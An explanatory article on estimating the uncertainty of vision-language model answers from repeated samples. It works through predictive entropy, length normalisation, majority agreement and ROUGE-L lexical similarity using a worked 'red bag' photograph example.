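# Estimating a vision-language model's uncertainty from repeated answers: predictive entropy, semantic entropy, lexical similarity and numerical sets

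## Estimating uncertainty by asking the same question many times

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a woman in a street and the question "What is she holding?", it might answer "a red bag". It might answer just as fluently if the photograph were too dark to show her hands, and the user couldn't tell from the wording that the answer was unreliable. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, so that a system can withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person. Some methods ask the model to state its confidence. Others ask it the same question about the same image several times and measure how much the answers differ.

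### Why the same question can get different answers

A VLM builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary at hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the answer or when the answer reaches a preset length.

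The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This example treats every word as one token and ignores the end marker. For the photograph above, suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "red" 0.8 after "a", and "bag" 0.75 after "a red". Then "a red bag" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30. If "handbag" has the remaining 0.25 at the last step, "a red handbag" has a probability of 0.10. Every possible string of words has a probability that can be calculated this way, but there are far too many strings to list, so researchers sample a few and estimate the uncertainty from those.

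Temperature controls how much the sampled answers vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. For example, the odds of "bag" over "handbag" are 3 to 1 at T = 1 and 9 to 1 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1 they are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, so "handbag" practically never appears. At T = 2 they shrink to 1.7 to 1. At zero temperature, the software takes the most probable token at each step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this does not always produce the most probable whole answer, but it is the usual approximation.

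### One answer for the user, ten for the score

The common procedure comes from work on text-only models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first drew a single answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt. This reference answer is the one a user would receive. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, varying only the random seed between them. To exclude very improbable words, they sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only from the group that held the top 90 percent of the probability. A formula then combined the ten samples into a single score, which should predict whether the reference answer is correct.

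In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) used the same temperatures and cut-offs on twelve VLMs of 2 to 72 billion parameters, with either five or ten samples. With ten samples, the model runs eleven times for each question instead of once.

Temperature 1 is a convention, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 gave the best scores on a trivia dataset. Higher temperatures cover more of the possible meanings but also produce more wrong answers. A year later, using newer models, Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling details. Temperature 1 has one clear advantage, which is that without sampling cut-offs, it is the only temperature at which the share of samples giving an answer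 estimates the probability the model assigns to that answer.

Some models don't let users lower the temperature. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a request for temperature 0.2 failed because the model accepted only the default value of 1. Without a low-temperature answer, the most common of the samples can serve as the reference answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes both ways of choosing a reference answer.

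### The assumption underneath

Predictive entropy, lexical similarity, semantic entropy and the number of distinct meanings are four standard measures that can be computed from the samples. All four assume that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the information needed to answer. This is plausible, since samples should vary when training has left several continuations about equally likely and nearly all agree when one is much more likely than the rest. Farquhar and colleagues use the term confabulations for errors that fit this pattern, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed would have produced a different claim. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions.

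The assumption can fail in both directions. A model can repeat the same wrong answer because it learned a common misconception or because the same flaw in its reasoning recurs on every run. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited the errors of two text-only models and resampled each question three times. All three resamples repeated the mistake in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and in two of eight by Claude Sonnet. These are very few errors and few resamples, but no measure of spread can detect an error that recurs in every resample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets confabulations and does not address systematic errors.

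The opposite failure occurs when answers vary but none is wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their method treated these as different meanings and flagged the question, although the answers do not conflict. This is more likely with photographs. If the woman has a bag in one hand and a phone in the other, a model asked what she is holding can keep alternating between two correct answers.

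### How researchers test a score

Measuring how often the assumption holds requires deciding which reference answers were right. Exact matching against the dataset's answer works for multiple choice, where the answer is an option number. It is too strict for free text, because "a red handbag" doesn't match "a red bag". A standard rule for visual question answering is more lenient. It compares an answer with those collected from ten people and gives full credit if at least four of them gave it, 0.9 for three, 0.6 for two and 0.3 for one. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) used this rule in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*.

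Kuhn and colleagues instead accepted any answer whose word overlap with the dataset's answer exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule can be far too lenient with short answers. "A red wallet" shares two of its three words, in order, with "a red bag", so it scores 0.67 and passes.

Longer answers need a judge that can recognise a paraphrase. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each full-sentence answer with the expected one, and they checked its verdicts against human ones. Seifi and colleagues used GPT-4o in the same way and told it to accept synonyms. A model judge also makes mistakes, and a yes-or-no verdict suits long answers poorly because one false detail can cause an otherwise good description to be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that how answers are judged strongly affects an experiment's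 conclusions, especially for free text.

With the labels in place, the most common yardstick is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Take five questions, sorted from least to most uncertain:

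| Question | Uncertainty score | Reference answer | Coverage if the system answers down to this row | Error rate on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | right | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.1 | wrong | 40% | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | right | 60% | 33% |
| D | 0.4 | right | 80% | 25% |
| E | 0.7 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. E outranks all three right answers. B outranks only A. That is four pairs out of six in the correct order, an AUROC of 0.67. (A tie counts as half.)

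AUROC evaluates the whole ranking, but a system that may decline to answer needs a cut-off. Whitehead and colleagues introduced two terms for this to visual question answering: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the error rate on that share. Coverage at a given risk is the largest share the system can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. In the table, a limit of 25 percent allows a coverage of 80 percent. At a limit of 20 percent, coverage falls to 20 percent, because the confident mistake on question B keeps the error rate above the limit for any larger share. One such error near the top of the ranking reduces coverage at a strict limit far more than it reduces AUROC.

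Coverage also depends on the model's accuracy. Seifi and colleagues give the maximum coverage for a perfect ranking as a / (1 − r), capped at 1, where a is accuracy and r is the risk limit. At a risk limit of 20 percent, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right could answer those 60 and another 15 that it gets wrong, since 15 errors in 75 answers is 20 percent. No uncertainty score could raise its coverage above 75 percent.

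### Self-consistency and majority agreement

The simplest score began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used prompts that lead a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Instead of taking the single top-ranked chain of reasoning, as others had, they sampled 40 chains at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and took a majority vote over the final answers, a method they called self-consistency. They reasoned that there can be many correct ways to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. One test question asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Zero-temperature decoding gave 40 miles, while sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 in different ways. On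 a set of grade-school maths problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

Almost in passing, Wang and colleagues also reported that the size of the majority tracked accuracy on those problems, and they suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate. Others took up the suggestion. By the time of *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), which compared five ways of turning samples into a confidence score, the share of answers that match the most common one was the standard choice. Welch and colleagues apply it to VLMs, with ten samples per question. The formula is a simple fraction:

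majority agreement = samples that match the most common answer ÷ all samples

One minus this fraction serves as an uncertainty score.

For the photograph of the woman, let five draws give the following:

| Sampled answer | Times drawn | Probability of this wording |
|---|---|---|
| "a red bag" | 2 | 0.30 |
| "red bag" | 1 | 0.15 |
| "a red handbag" | 1 | 0.10 |
| "a wallet" | 1 | 0.05 |

The four wordings account for 0.60 of the probability, and answers that did not come up in five draws account for the other 0.40. By exact wording, the most common answer is "a red bag", with a majority agreement of 2/5. "Red bag" plainly means the same thing, and counting it raises agreement to 3/5. Whether to count "a red handbag" as well is a matter of judgement, because a handbag is a specific kind of bag. A strict reader would leave it out, while a reader who only wants to know what the woman is holding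 would include it, raising agreement to 4/5. A system that withholds answers when agreement is below one half would withhold this one at 2/5 but give it at 3/5 or 4/5.

Wang and colleagues could avoid this problem because their answers were mostly numbers or options from a fixed list. For free text, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4.1 group ten sampled answers by meaning before counting, on the grounds that exact matching would understate agreement. Grouping adds a second source of error, because models make mistakes and even human raters sometimes disagree. The same paper cites a figure of 87 percent for how often human raters agree on whether one short answer implies another.

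Majority agreement has two further weaknesses. Ten samples allow at most ten different values, so many questions tie, and a cut-off has to accept or reject tied questions together. Majority agreement also describes the most common answer, which need not be the reference answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which belongs to a question, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. If the low-temperature reference answer in the example had been "a wallet", the agreement of 4/5 would have described a different answer, and the share of samples matching the reference answer, 1/5, would have been the better guide.

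### White-box and black-box scores

Majority agreement does not use the last column of that table. It needs only the text of the answers, so it is a black-box score, available for any model that a user can query repeatedly. White-box scores need the model's token probabilities or internal states. Predictive entropy and the original form of semantic entropy are both white-box scores. Farquhar and colleagues also devised a version of semantic entropy that needs only text, because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments.

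OpenAI later made GPT-4's probabilities available, but access has been inconsistent since. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). One developer in the thread still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A team that builds on a white-box score may therefore lose it at the next upgrade. Models with downloadable weights avoid this risk, and Seifi and colleagues used only these models because they could not compare both kinds of score on others.

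## Predictive entropy: how spread out the possible answers are

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. It is high when the probability is spread over many answers. Majority agreement counts five sampled answers as five equal votes, while predictive entropy also takes into account how probable each answer was under the model.

Entropy starts from the surprise of a single answer, defined as −ln P, where P is the answer's probability. A certain answer has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.30 has 1.20, and one with 0.05 has 3.00. These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability:

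H = − Σ P(answer | image, question) × ln P(answer | image, question)

The sum runs over every possible answer. A model that always gives the same answer in the same words has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely answers give ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and ten give ln 10, or 2.30.

Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, its surprise is a sum with one term per token. For "a red bag":

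−ln 0.30 = −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.75 = 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.29 = 1.20

### Estimating the entropy from samples

Nobody can compute the full sum for free-text answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, and a computer that scored a million of them per second would need about 32 years for one question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) checked the sampling estimate against true values on a synthetic example small enough to list every sequence. But if a question is multiple choice and the answer is a single letter, the next-token probabilities contain the whole distribution, so one run of the model gives the exact entropy.

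Entropy is an expected value, the average surprise of an answer drawn from the model, so averaging the surprise of a handful of sampled answers approximates it. This average needs no explicit weights because probable answers are sampled more often.

predictive entropy ≈ −(1/N) × [ln P(sample 1) + ln P(sample 2) + … + ln P(sample N)]

For the woman in the photograph, the calculation looks like this. The last two columns are for a variant that corrects for length.

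| Sampled answer | Times drawn | Probability | Surprise | Tokens | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red bag" | 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3 | 0.40 |
| "red bag" | 1 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.95 |
| "a red handbag" | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3 | 0.77 |
| "a wallet" | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Average over five draws | | | **1.92** | | **0.80** |

The estimate is 1.92 nats, the same entropy as a choice among about seven equally likely answers.

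Five draws give a rough estimate. If the fifth had been another "a red bag" instead of "a wallet", the estimate would have dropped to 1.56. Kuhn and colleagues point out that improbable answers dominate such averages because their logarithms are so large in magnitude. The exact entropy also depends on how many answers were never drawn and how they share their probability, which totals 0.40 in this example. It is 2.22 nats if there are eight of them at 0.05 each, and 2.87 if there are forty at 0.01.

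*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that estimates for a Llama model's worked answers rose steadily as the number of samples went from 4 to 64, and attributes this to rare answers that small samples miss. The plain average has the same expected value for any number of samples, so it shouldn't rise this way over many repetitions. Some of the rise may come from how the paper computed its estimate. Still, a single small sample can easily miss the rare answers and give an estimate that is too low.

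### How much of the figure is wording

Part of the 1.92 nats comes from doubt about what the woman is holding, and part comes from the choice between the wordings "a red bag" and "red bag". We can separate the two parts exactly because the surprise of an answer equals the surprise of its meaning plus the surprise of its wording given that meaning.

If a handbag counts as a bag, the three sampled wordings for the red bag have a combined probability of 0.55. The surprise of "a red bag", 1.20, then splits into 0.60 for the meaning (−ln 0.55) and 0.61 for the wording (−ln(0.30/0.55)), with the difference due to rounding. "A wallet" has no other wording among the samples, so all of its surprise comes from the meaning. On average over the five draws, 1.08 nats of surprise come from the meaning and 0.84 from the wording.

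So 44 percent of the score comes from variation in wording rather than uncertainty about what is in her hand. If a handbag counts as a different answer, the wording part is 0.38 nats. Both figures are minimums, because including unsampled wordings such as "the red bag" would raise the probability of the meaning and attribute more of the surprise to wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model is entirely certain of a fact but still looks highly uncertain because it can phrase the fact in many ways.

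### Length normalisation

Longer answers have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a surprise of 0.32 nats and a thirty-token answer 3.16 nats, although the model is equally sure at every step. A system that withheld answers above some fixed entropy would mostly withhold long ones.

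The usual correction comes from Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. It divides the surprise of each sampled answer by its number of tokens before averaging:

length-normalised predictive entropy = −(1/N) × Σ [ln P(sample i) ÷ number of tokens in sample i]

For the photograph, this gives 0.80 nats per token.

The correction has two drawbacks. In the table, "a red handbag" is less probable than "red bag", yet it contributes less to the normalised score, 0.77 against 0.95, because its surprise is divided by one more token. Normalisation also dilutes doubt about a single word. Suppose a model is certain of every word in "The woman is holding a red bag in her left hand" except "left", and gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. Both sentences have a surprise of 0.69 nats, which becomes 0.06 when divided by eleven tokens. If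 the model had answered with the single word "left" or "right", the same doubt would have scored 0.69.

There is also a theoretical objection to length normalisation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out that a length-normalised probability is no longer the probability that the model produces the answer, so the result is not strictly an entropy. Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that uncertainty does not, on average, depend on length. They doubt that this holds when the expected answers are short, since a long answer to a question that needs one word may well mean that the model is uncertain.

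Results on VLMs support this. Welch and colleagues computed predictive entropy with and without length normalisation for four models answering without written-out reasoning. They compared the two versions using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when a score ranks answers perfectly and 0 when it does no better than random. Normalisation lowered the ratio by 0.016 to 0.080 for every model on both OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, and MathVista, which needs visual mathematics. Answers on these datasets averaged only about two tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. On a multiple-choice dataset with one-token answers, the two versions were nearly identical, as expected.

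Length can be informative in long answers too. In experiments on text-only maths problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalising a solution's log-probability made it worse at detecting errors, and that length alone was competitive at detecting them.

However, some of the apparent value of length may come from how answers are marked. Word overlap with a short dataset answer tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so an overlap rule marks more long answers wrong. This makes any uncertainty score that rises with length look better than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that a bias shared by the score and the marking rule distorts AUROC rankings. Of the seven marking methods they tested, using a language model as judge was the least biased by length.

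### Different quantities under one name

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and noted that the field has no universally accepted definition of uncertainty and no consistent terminology. For example, *LProp* (2026) uses "predictive entropy" for the sampling estimate above, which Welch and colleagues call Monte Carlo sequence entropy. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, use the same term for the length-normalised version. The same five samples would therefore have a "predictive entropy" of 1.92 in one paper and 0.80 in the other.

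Other papers use "predictive entropy" to mean token entropy, which needs only one answer. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens at each position, either averaged over the answer or taken at its maximum. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) call the average "predictive entropy" in *VAUQ*, a method for VLMs.

Calculating this for "a red bag" requires a few more probabilities. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.5, "red" with 0.2, or one of three other words with 0.1 each. After "a", the next token is "red" with probability 0.8, "wallet" with 0.1, or one other word with 0.1. After "a red", it is "bag" with probability 0.75 or "handbag" with 0.25, as before. The entropies at the three positions are 1.36, 0.64 and 0.56 nats, with an average of 0.85 and a maximum of 1.36.

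Predictive entropy, the entropy over whole answers, equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled answer, so averaging this sum over many samples gives another valid estimate. A single answer is not enough, because it leaves out the branches the model did not take. For example, the token entropies along "a red bag" add up to 2.56 nats, while the exact predictive entropy is 2.22 nats if the unsampled answers have a probability of 0.05 each. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) also distinguishes the choices behind one sequence from the whole tree of possible choices.

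Token entropy also differs from the surprise of the answer, because it ignores which token the answer contains. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the token entropy is low whether the answer reads "yes" or "no", but the surprise of "no" is high. This probably explains a result in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which tested VLMs on yes-or-no questions about objects in images, using answers that the models had not written themselves. On the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of such questions, a random score would have reached 49 on the paper's 100-point measure of error detection. Average token entropy reached 49 to 50, and average token probability reached 77 to 92. The gap should largely disappear when a model writes its own answers and picks the likelier option, because with two options the higher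 probability determines the entropy.

*Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) adds to the confusion by using "average predictive entropy" to mean the surprise per token of a single answer, which is 0.40 for "a red bag".

Another calculation ignores token probabilities and takes the entropy of the answer frequencies. In the example, "A red bag" makes up two fifths of the samples and the other three wordings one fifth each, which gives 1.33 nats. With five samples, this figure can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61, however many answers the model could have given. Grouping the answers by meaning before counting them gives discrete semantic entropy. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) groups answers by meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and calls the resulting entropy "predictive entropy", though most papers would call it "semantic entropy".

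| Quantity | Based on | Value in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, sampling estimate | five samples and their probabilities | 1.92 |
| The same, length-normalised | five samples and their probabilities | 0.80 |
| Surprise per token of "a red bag" | one answer and its probability | 0.40 |
| Token entropy of "a red bag", average | next-token distributions along one answer | 0.85 |
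| Token entropy of "a red bag", maximum | next-token distributions along one answer | 1.36 |
| Entropy of answer frequencies | the text of five samples | 1.33 |

A cut-off tuned on one of these is useless for another, so the formula in a paper matters more than the name.

### Samples can contradict each other without raising the score

The sampling estimate never compares one sample with another. If five draws all produce the same answer, and that answer has a probability of 0.15, the estimate is 1.90 nats. It is also 1.90 nats if the draws produce five contradictory answers, each with a probability of 0.15. Many more draws would distinguish the two cases, since an answer with a probability of 0.15 can't keep coming up every time, but five or ten may not.

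Sampling more answers doesn't help if the spread comes from wording. A model with ten equally likely ways of saying that the woman is holding a red bag has an entropy of 2.30 nats, even though all ten mean the same thing. Another model, asked which hand she is using, answers "left" half the time and "right" half the time. Its entropy is only 0.69 nats, although the two answers contradict each other. A system that withheld answers above 1 nat would therefore withhold the consistent answer about the red bag and show the left-or-right guess.

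When two contradictory answers come up equally often, each can have a probability of at most 0.5, so the plain estimate can't stay below 0.69 nats. Length normalisation removes this lower limit. For the eleven-token sentences about the left and right hand, the normalised score was 0.06, which corresponds to an average probability of 0.94 per token. Welch and colleagues warn that different answers can produce a low score if each has a high likelihood on its own. The limit also disappears when a model reasons first and the score covers only the final answer, because each chain of reasoning can make its own conclusion almost certain.

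### What the image changes

Predictive entropy for a VLM uses P(answer | image, question) in place of a text-only model's P(answer | question). The sum, the sampling estimate and the length correction stay the same. A different image changes the token probabilities and therefore the entropy.

But entropy reduces the whole distribution to one number, and different situations can produce the same number. In a photograph too dark to show the woman's hands, a model might answer "a bag" or "a phone" with equal probability. In a clear photograph where she has a bag in one hand and a phone in the other, it might also split evenly between those answers because the question doesn't specify which hand. And when she is clearly holding only a red bag, it might split evenly between "a red bag" and "red bag". The entropy is 0.69 nats in all three cases, but only the dark photograph calls for withholding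 the answer or asking for a better picture. The two-handed case calls for a clearer question, and the last one needs no action.

Kuhn and colleagues describe predictive entropy as a measure of total uncertainty. Researchers often divide this into uncertainty inherent in the data and uncertainty from missing knowledge. Estimating the second part usually takes an ensemble of separately trained models, as Malinin and Gales used, but training an ensemble of large models often takes too much compute. Separating the two parts would still not show whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the question.

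Low entropy is also ambiguous. A model asked about the colour of a banana can give "yellow" a high probability because bananas are usually yellow in text, even when the one in the photograph is blue. Park and colleagues therefore compare the entropy when the model is given the image with the entropy when it is not.

### Token probabilities and temperature

The sampling estimate needs the probability of every token the model drew, while token entropy needs the whole distribution at each position. Commercial services generally return only part of that distribution. *HepUKE* (2026), which applies token entropy to physics-analysis code, uses the 20 reported alternatives and treats everything outside them as one extra token. This makes the entropy too low. For example, 100 unreported tokens with probability 0.001 each should contribute 0.69 nats, but merged into one token with probability 0.1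 they contribute 0.23. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) adds a similar extra token to the probabilities from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services and says its entropies are probably slightly too low.

Temperature changes the entropy even when the model and the image stay the same. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) states that token entropy falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero, and approaches its maximum at very high temperatures, as every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. For the choice between "bag" and "handbag", the entropy is 0.33 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.56 at 1 and 0.66 at 2.

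The same paper warns that the probabilities a system returns may not be the ones it used for sampling. If the software samples at temperature 0.5 but reports the probabilities for temperature 1, the sampling estimate for this choice is 0.40 nats, which doesn't match the entropy at either temperature. Cutting off improbable tokens before sampling causes a similar mismatch. Reporting probabilities at a different temperature can be useful for token entropy, because the probabilities at temperature 1 still show uncertainty when the answer was sampled at a temperature near zero.

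Kuhn and colleagues found that a sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best for both their own method and length-normalised entropy. They argued that earlier work had made predictive entropy a weaker baseline by sampling at a temperature of 1. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) suggests that sampling-based black-box scores would probably not work at all at very low temperatures.

Scores computed from a single answer also depend on the temperature, some more than others. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested a small text-only model on 500 maths problems at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1. The AUROC of scores averaged over tokens rose with the temperature, while scores summed over the whole answer, without length normalisation, were among the strongest at every temperature.

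## Lexical similarity: how many words the answers share

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers, and low overlap counts as high uncertainty. Unlike the sampling estimate of predictive entropy, it compares the samples with each other and needs only their text.

### From machine translation to question answering

The measure comes from machine translation, where a user who can't read the original can't easily tell a good translation from a fluent but bad one. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to predict translation quality without training on human ratings. They translated each sentence 30 times with dropout on, which disables a random selection of the network's neurons on each run, and averaged the similarity between the translations. Using more than ten runs improved the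 results very little.

The system translated one of their Estonian sentences, about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika, as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". Repeated runs replaced "candle" with "penny" or "carpenter", and one run produced a "chicken's gavel" and a "coffin". A well-translated sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints barely changed between runs, except that "split" once became "gap".

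Professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 100. The correlation between average similarity and these ratings was 0.51 for Sinhala to English and 0.60 for Nepali to English. A model trained on thousands of rated translations reached 0.47 and 0.55. For English to German the correlation was only 0.17. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this to nearly all of those translations being good, which left little difference in quality to predict.

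Kuhn and colleagues adopted the measure as a baseline for question answering, with two changes. They varied the answers by sampling tokens at random, without dropout, and they measured overlap with ROUGE-L instead of METEOR, which Fomicheva and colleagues had used. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the ROUGE-L version to VLMs, including closed Gemini models for which they could not compute white-box scores.

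### Averaging over pairs

For N sampled answers there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 10 pairs for five samples and 45 for ten. The measure is the mean over all of them:

lexical similarity = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) ÷ (N(N − 1)/2)

To get an uncertainty score, some papers put a minus sign in front and others subtract the result from 1. The ranking of questions is the same either way. (The sum that Fomicheva and colleagues print runs over each pair twice but divides by the number of distinct pairs, so taken literally it gives double the average. That doesn't affect the ranking either.)

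ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "a red bag" and "red bag" this is "red bag", two words long. Precision is that length divided by the number of words in the first answer, 2/3. Recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the second, 2/2. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.80

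This simplifies to twice the length of the common subsequence divided by the total number of words in both answers, here 4/5. It is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no word in common.

The five samples about the woman in the photograph form these ten pairs:

| Pair | Number of such pairs | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a red bag" and "a red bag" | 1 | "a red bag" | 1.00 |
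| "a red bag" and "red bag" | 2 | "red bag" | 0.80 |
| "a red bag" and "a red handbag" | 2 | "a red" | 0.67 |
| "a red bag" and "a wallet" | 2 | "a" | 0.40 |
| "red bag" and "a red handbag" | 1 | "red" | 0.40 |
| "a red handbag" and "a wallet" | 1 | "a" | 0.40 |
| "red bag" and "a wallet" | 1 | none | 0.00 |
| Average over ten pairs | | | **0.55** |

The lexical similarity is 0.55, or an uncertainty of 0.45 if we subtract it from 1.

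Some of that 0.55 is due to the word "a". It is the only word that "a wallet" shares with "a red bag", yet the pair scores 0.40. If the software strips articles before comparing, the average drops to 0.45. Content words can mislead as well. If the fourth answer had been "a red wallet" instead of "a red handbag", two of the five samples would contain "wallet", yet the average would rise to 0.59. This is because "a red wallet" overlaps with "a red bag" just as much as "a red handbag" does, and overlaps more with "a wallet".

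The average describes the samples as a group, so it is the same whichever answer the user received. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021), a follow-up on machine translation, also compares each sample with the translation given to the user. For the photograph, this comparison gives 0.77 if the user received "a red bag" and 0.44 if the user received "a wallet".

### One name, several measures

Papers use different metrics to compute "lexical similarity". METEOR, the original choice, can match words that share a stem or are listed as synonyms, so it can give credit for "sofa" and "couch", while ROUGE-L can't. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words, so the software needs a special rule for answers shorter than four words. Agnimo and colleagues treat the ROUGE-L and BLEU versions as separate scores.

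Jaccard similarity is simpler than any of these. It divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in either. "A red bag" and "red bag" share two words out of three, which gives 0.67, compared with 0.80 for ROUGE-L. The average Jaccard similarity for the photograph is 0.43. *Generating with Confidence* uses the name "lexical similarity" only for average ROUGE-L, but another of its scores, the Jaccard version of "Deg", is in effect a lexical similarity measure too. It is an average distance between pairs of answers, and for a fixed number of samples it ranks questions exactly as the average Jaccard similarity would.

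ROUGE-L itself has variants. One, in image-captioning code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, uses a parameter of 1.2 to give recall more weight than precision, so the score depends on which answer comes first. "A red bag" and "red bag" score 0.83 in one order and 0.77 in the other.

Lexical similarity also depends on how the answers are generated. In *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, Shi, Yue and colleagues included it in a comparison on 13 VLMs, but they generated the ten answers at a temperature of 0.1 from progressively blurred images and reworded questions, so the answers varied mostly because the input changed. When answers are instead sampled repeatedly from the same input, their average similarity depends on the temperature, so a cut-off chosen at a temperature of 0.5 will not suit samples drawn at 1.

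### Pairs that word overlap gets wrong

Word overlap is a proxy for agreement between answers, and it's easy to find pairs where it fails. The pair about Paris is from Kuhn and colleagues, and "France's" counts as one word in its scores.

| Pair | Same meaning? | ROUGE-L | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sofa" and "couch" | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Left" and "it is on the left" | yes | 0.33 | 0.20 |
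| "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" | no | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "It is on the left" and "it is on the right" | no | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "The woman is holding a bag" and "the woman is not holding a bag" | no | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Every contradictory pair here has a higher ROUGE-L score than every pair that agrees. The pairs are hand-picked, but none is unusual, and questions about position are common in visual question answering. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so it correctly scores the two sentences about Paris as identical, but it does the same for the two that swap the cup and the plate. *Generating with Confidence* lists word order and negation as known weaknesses of Jaccard similarity.

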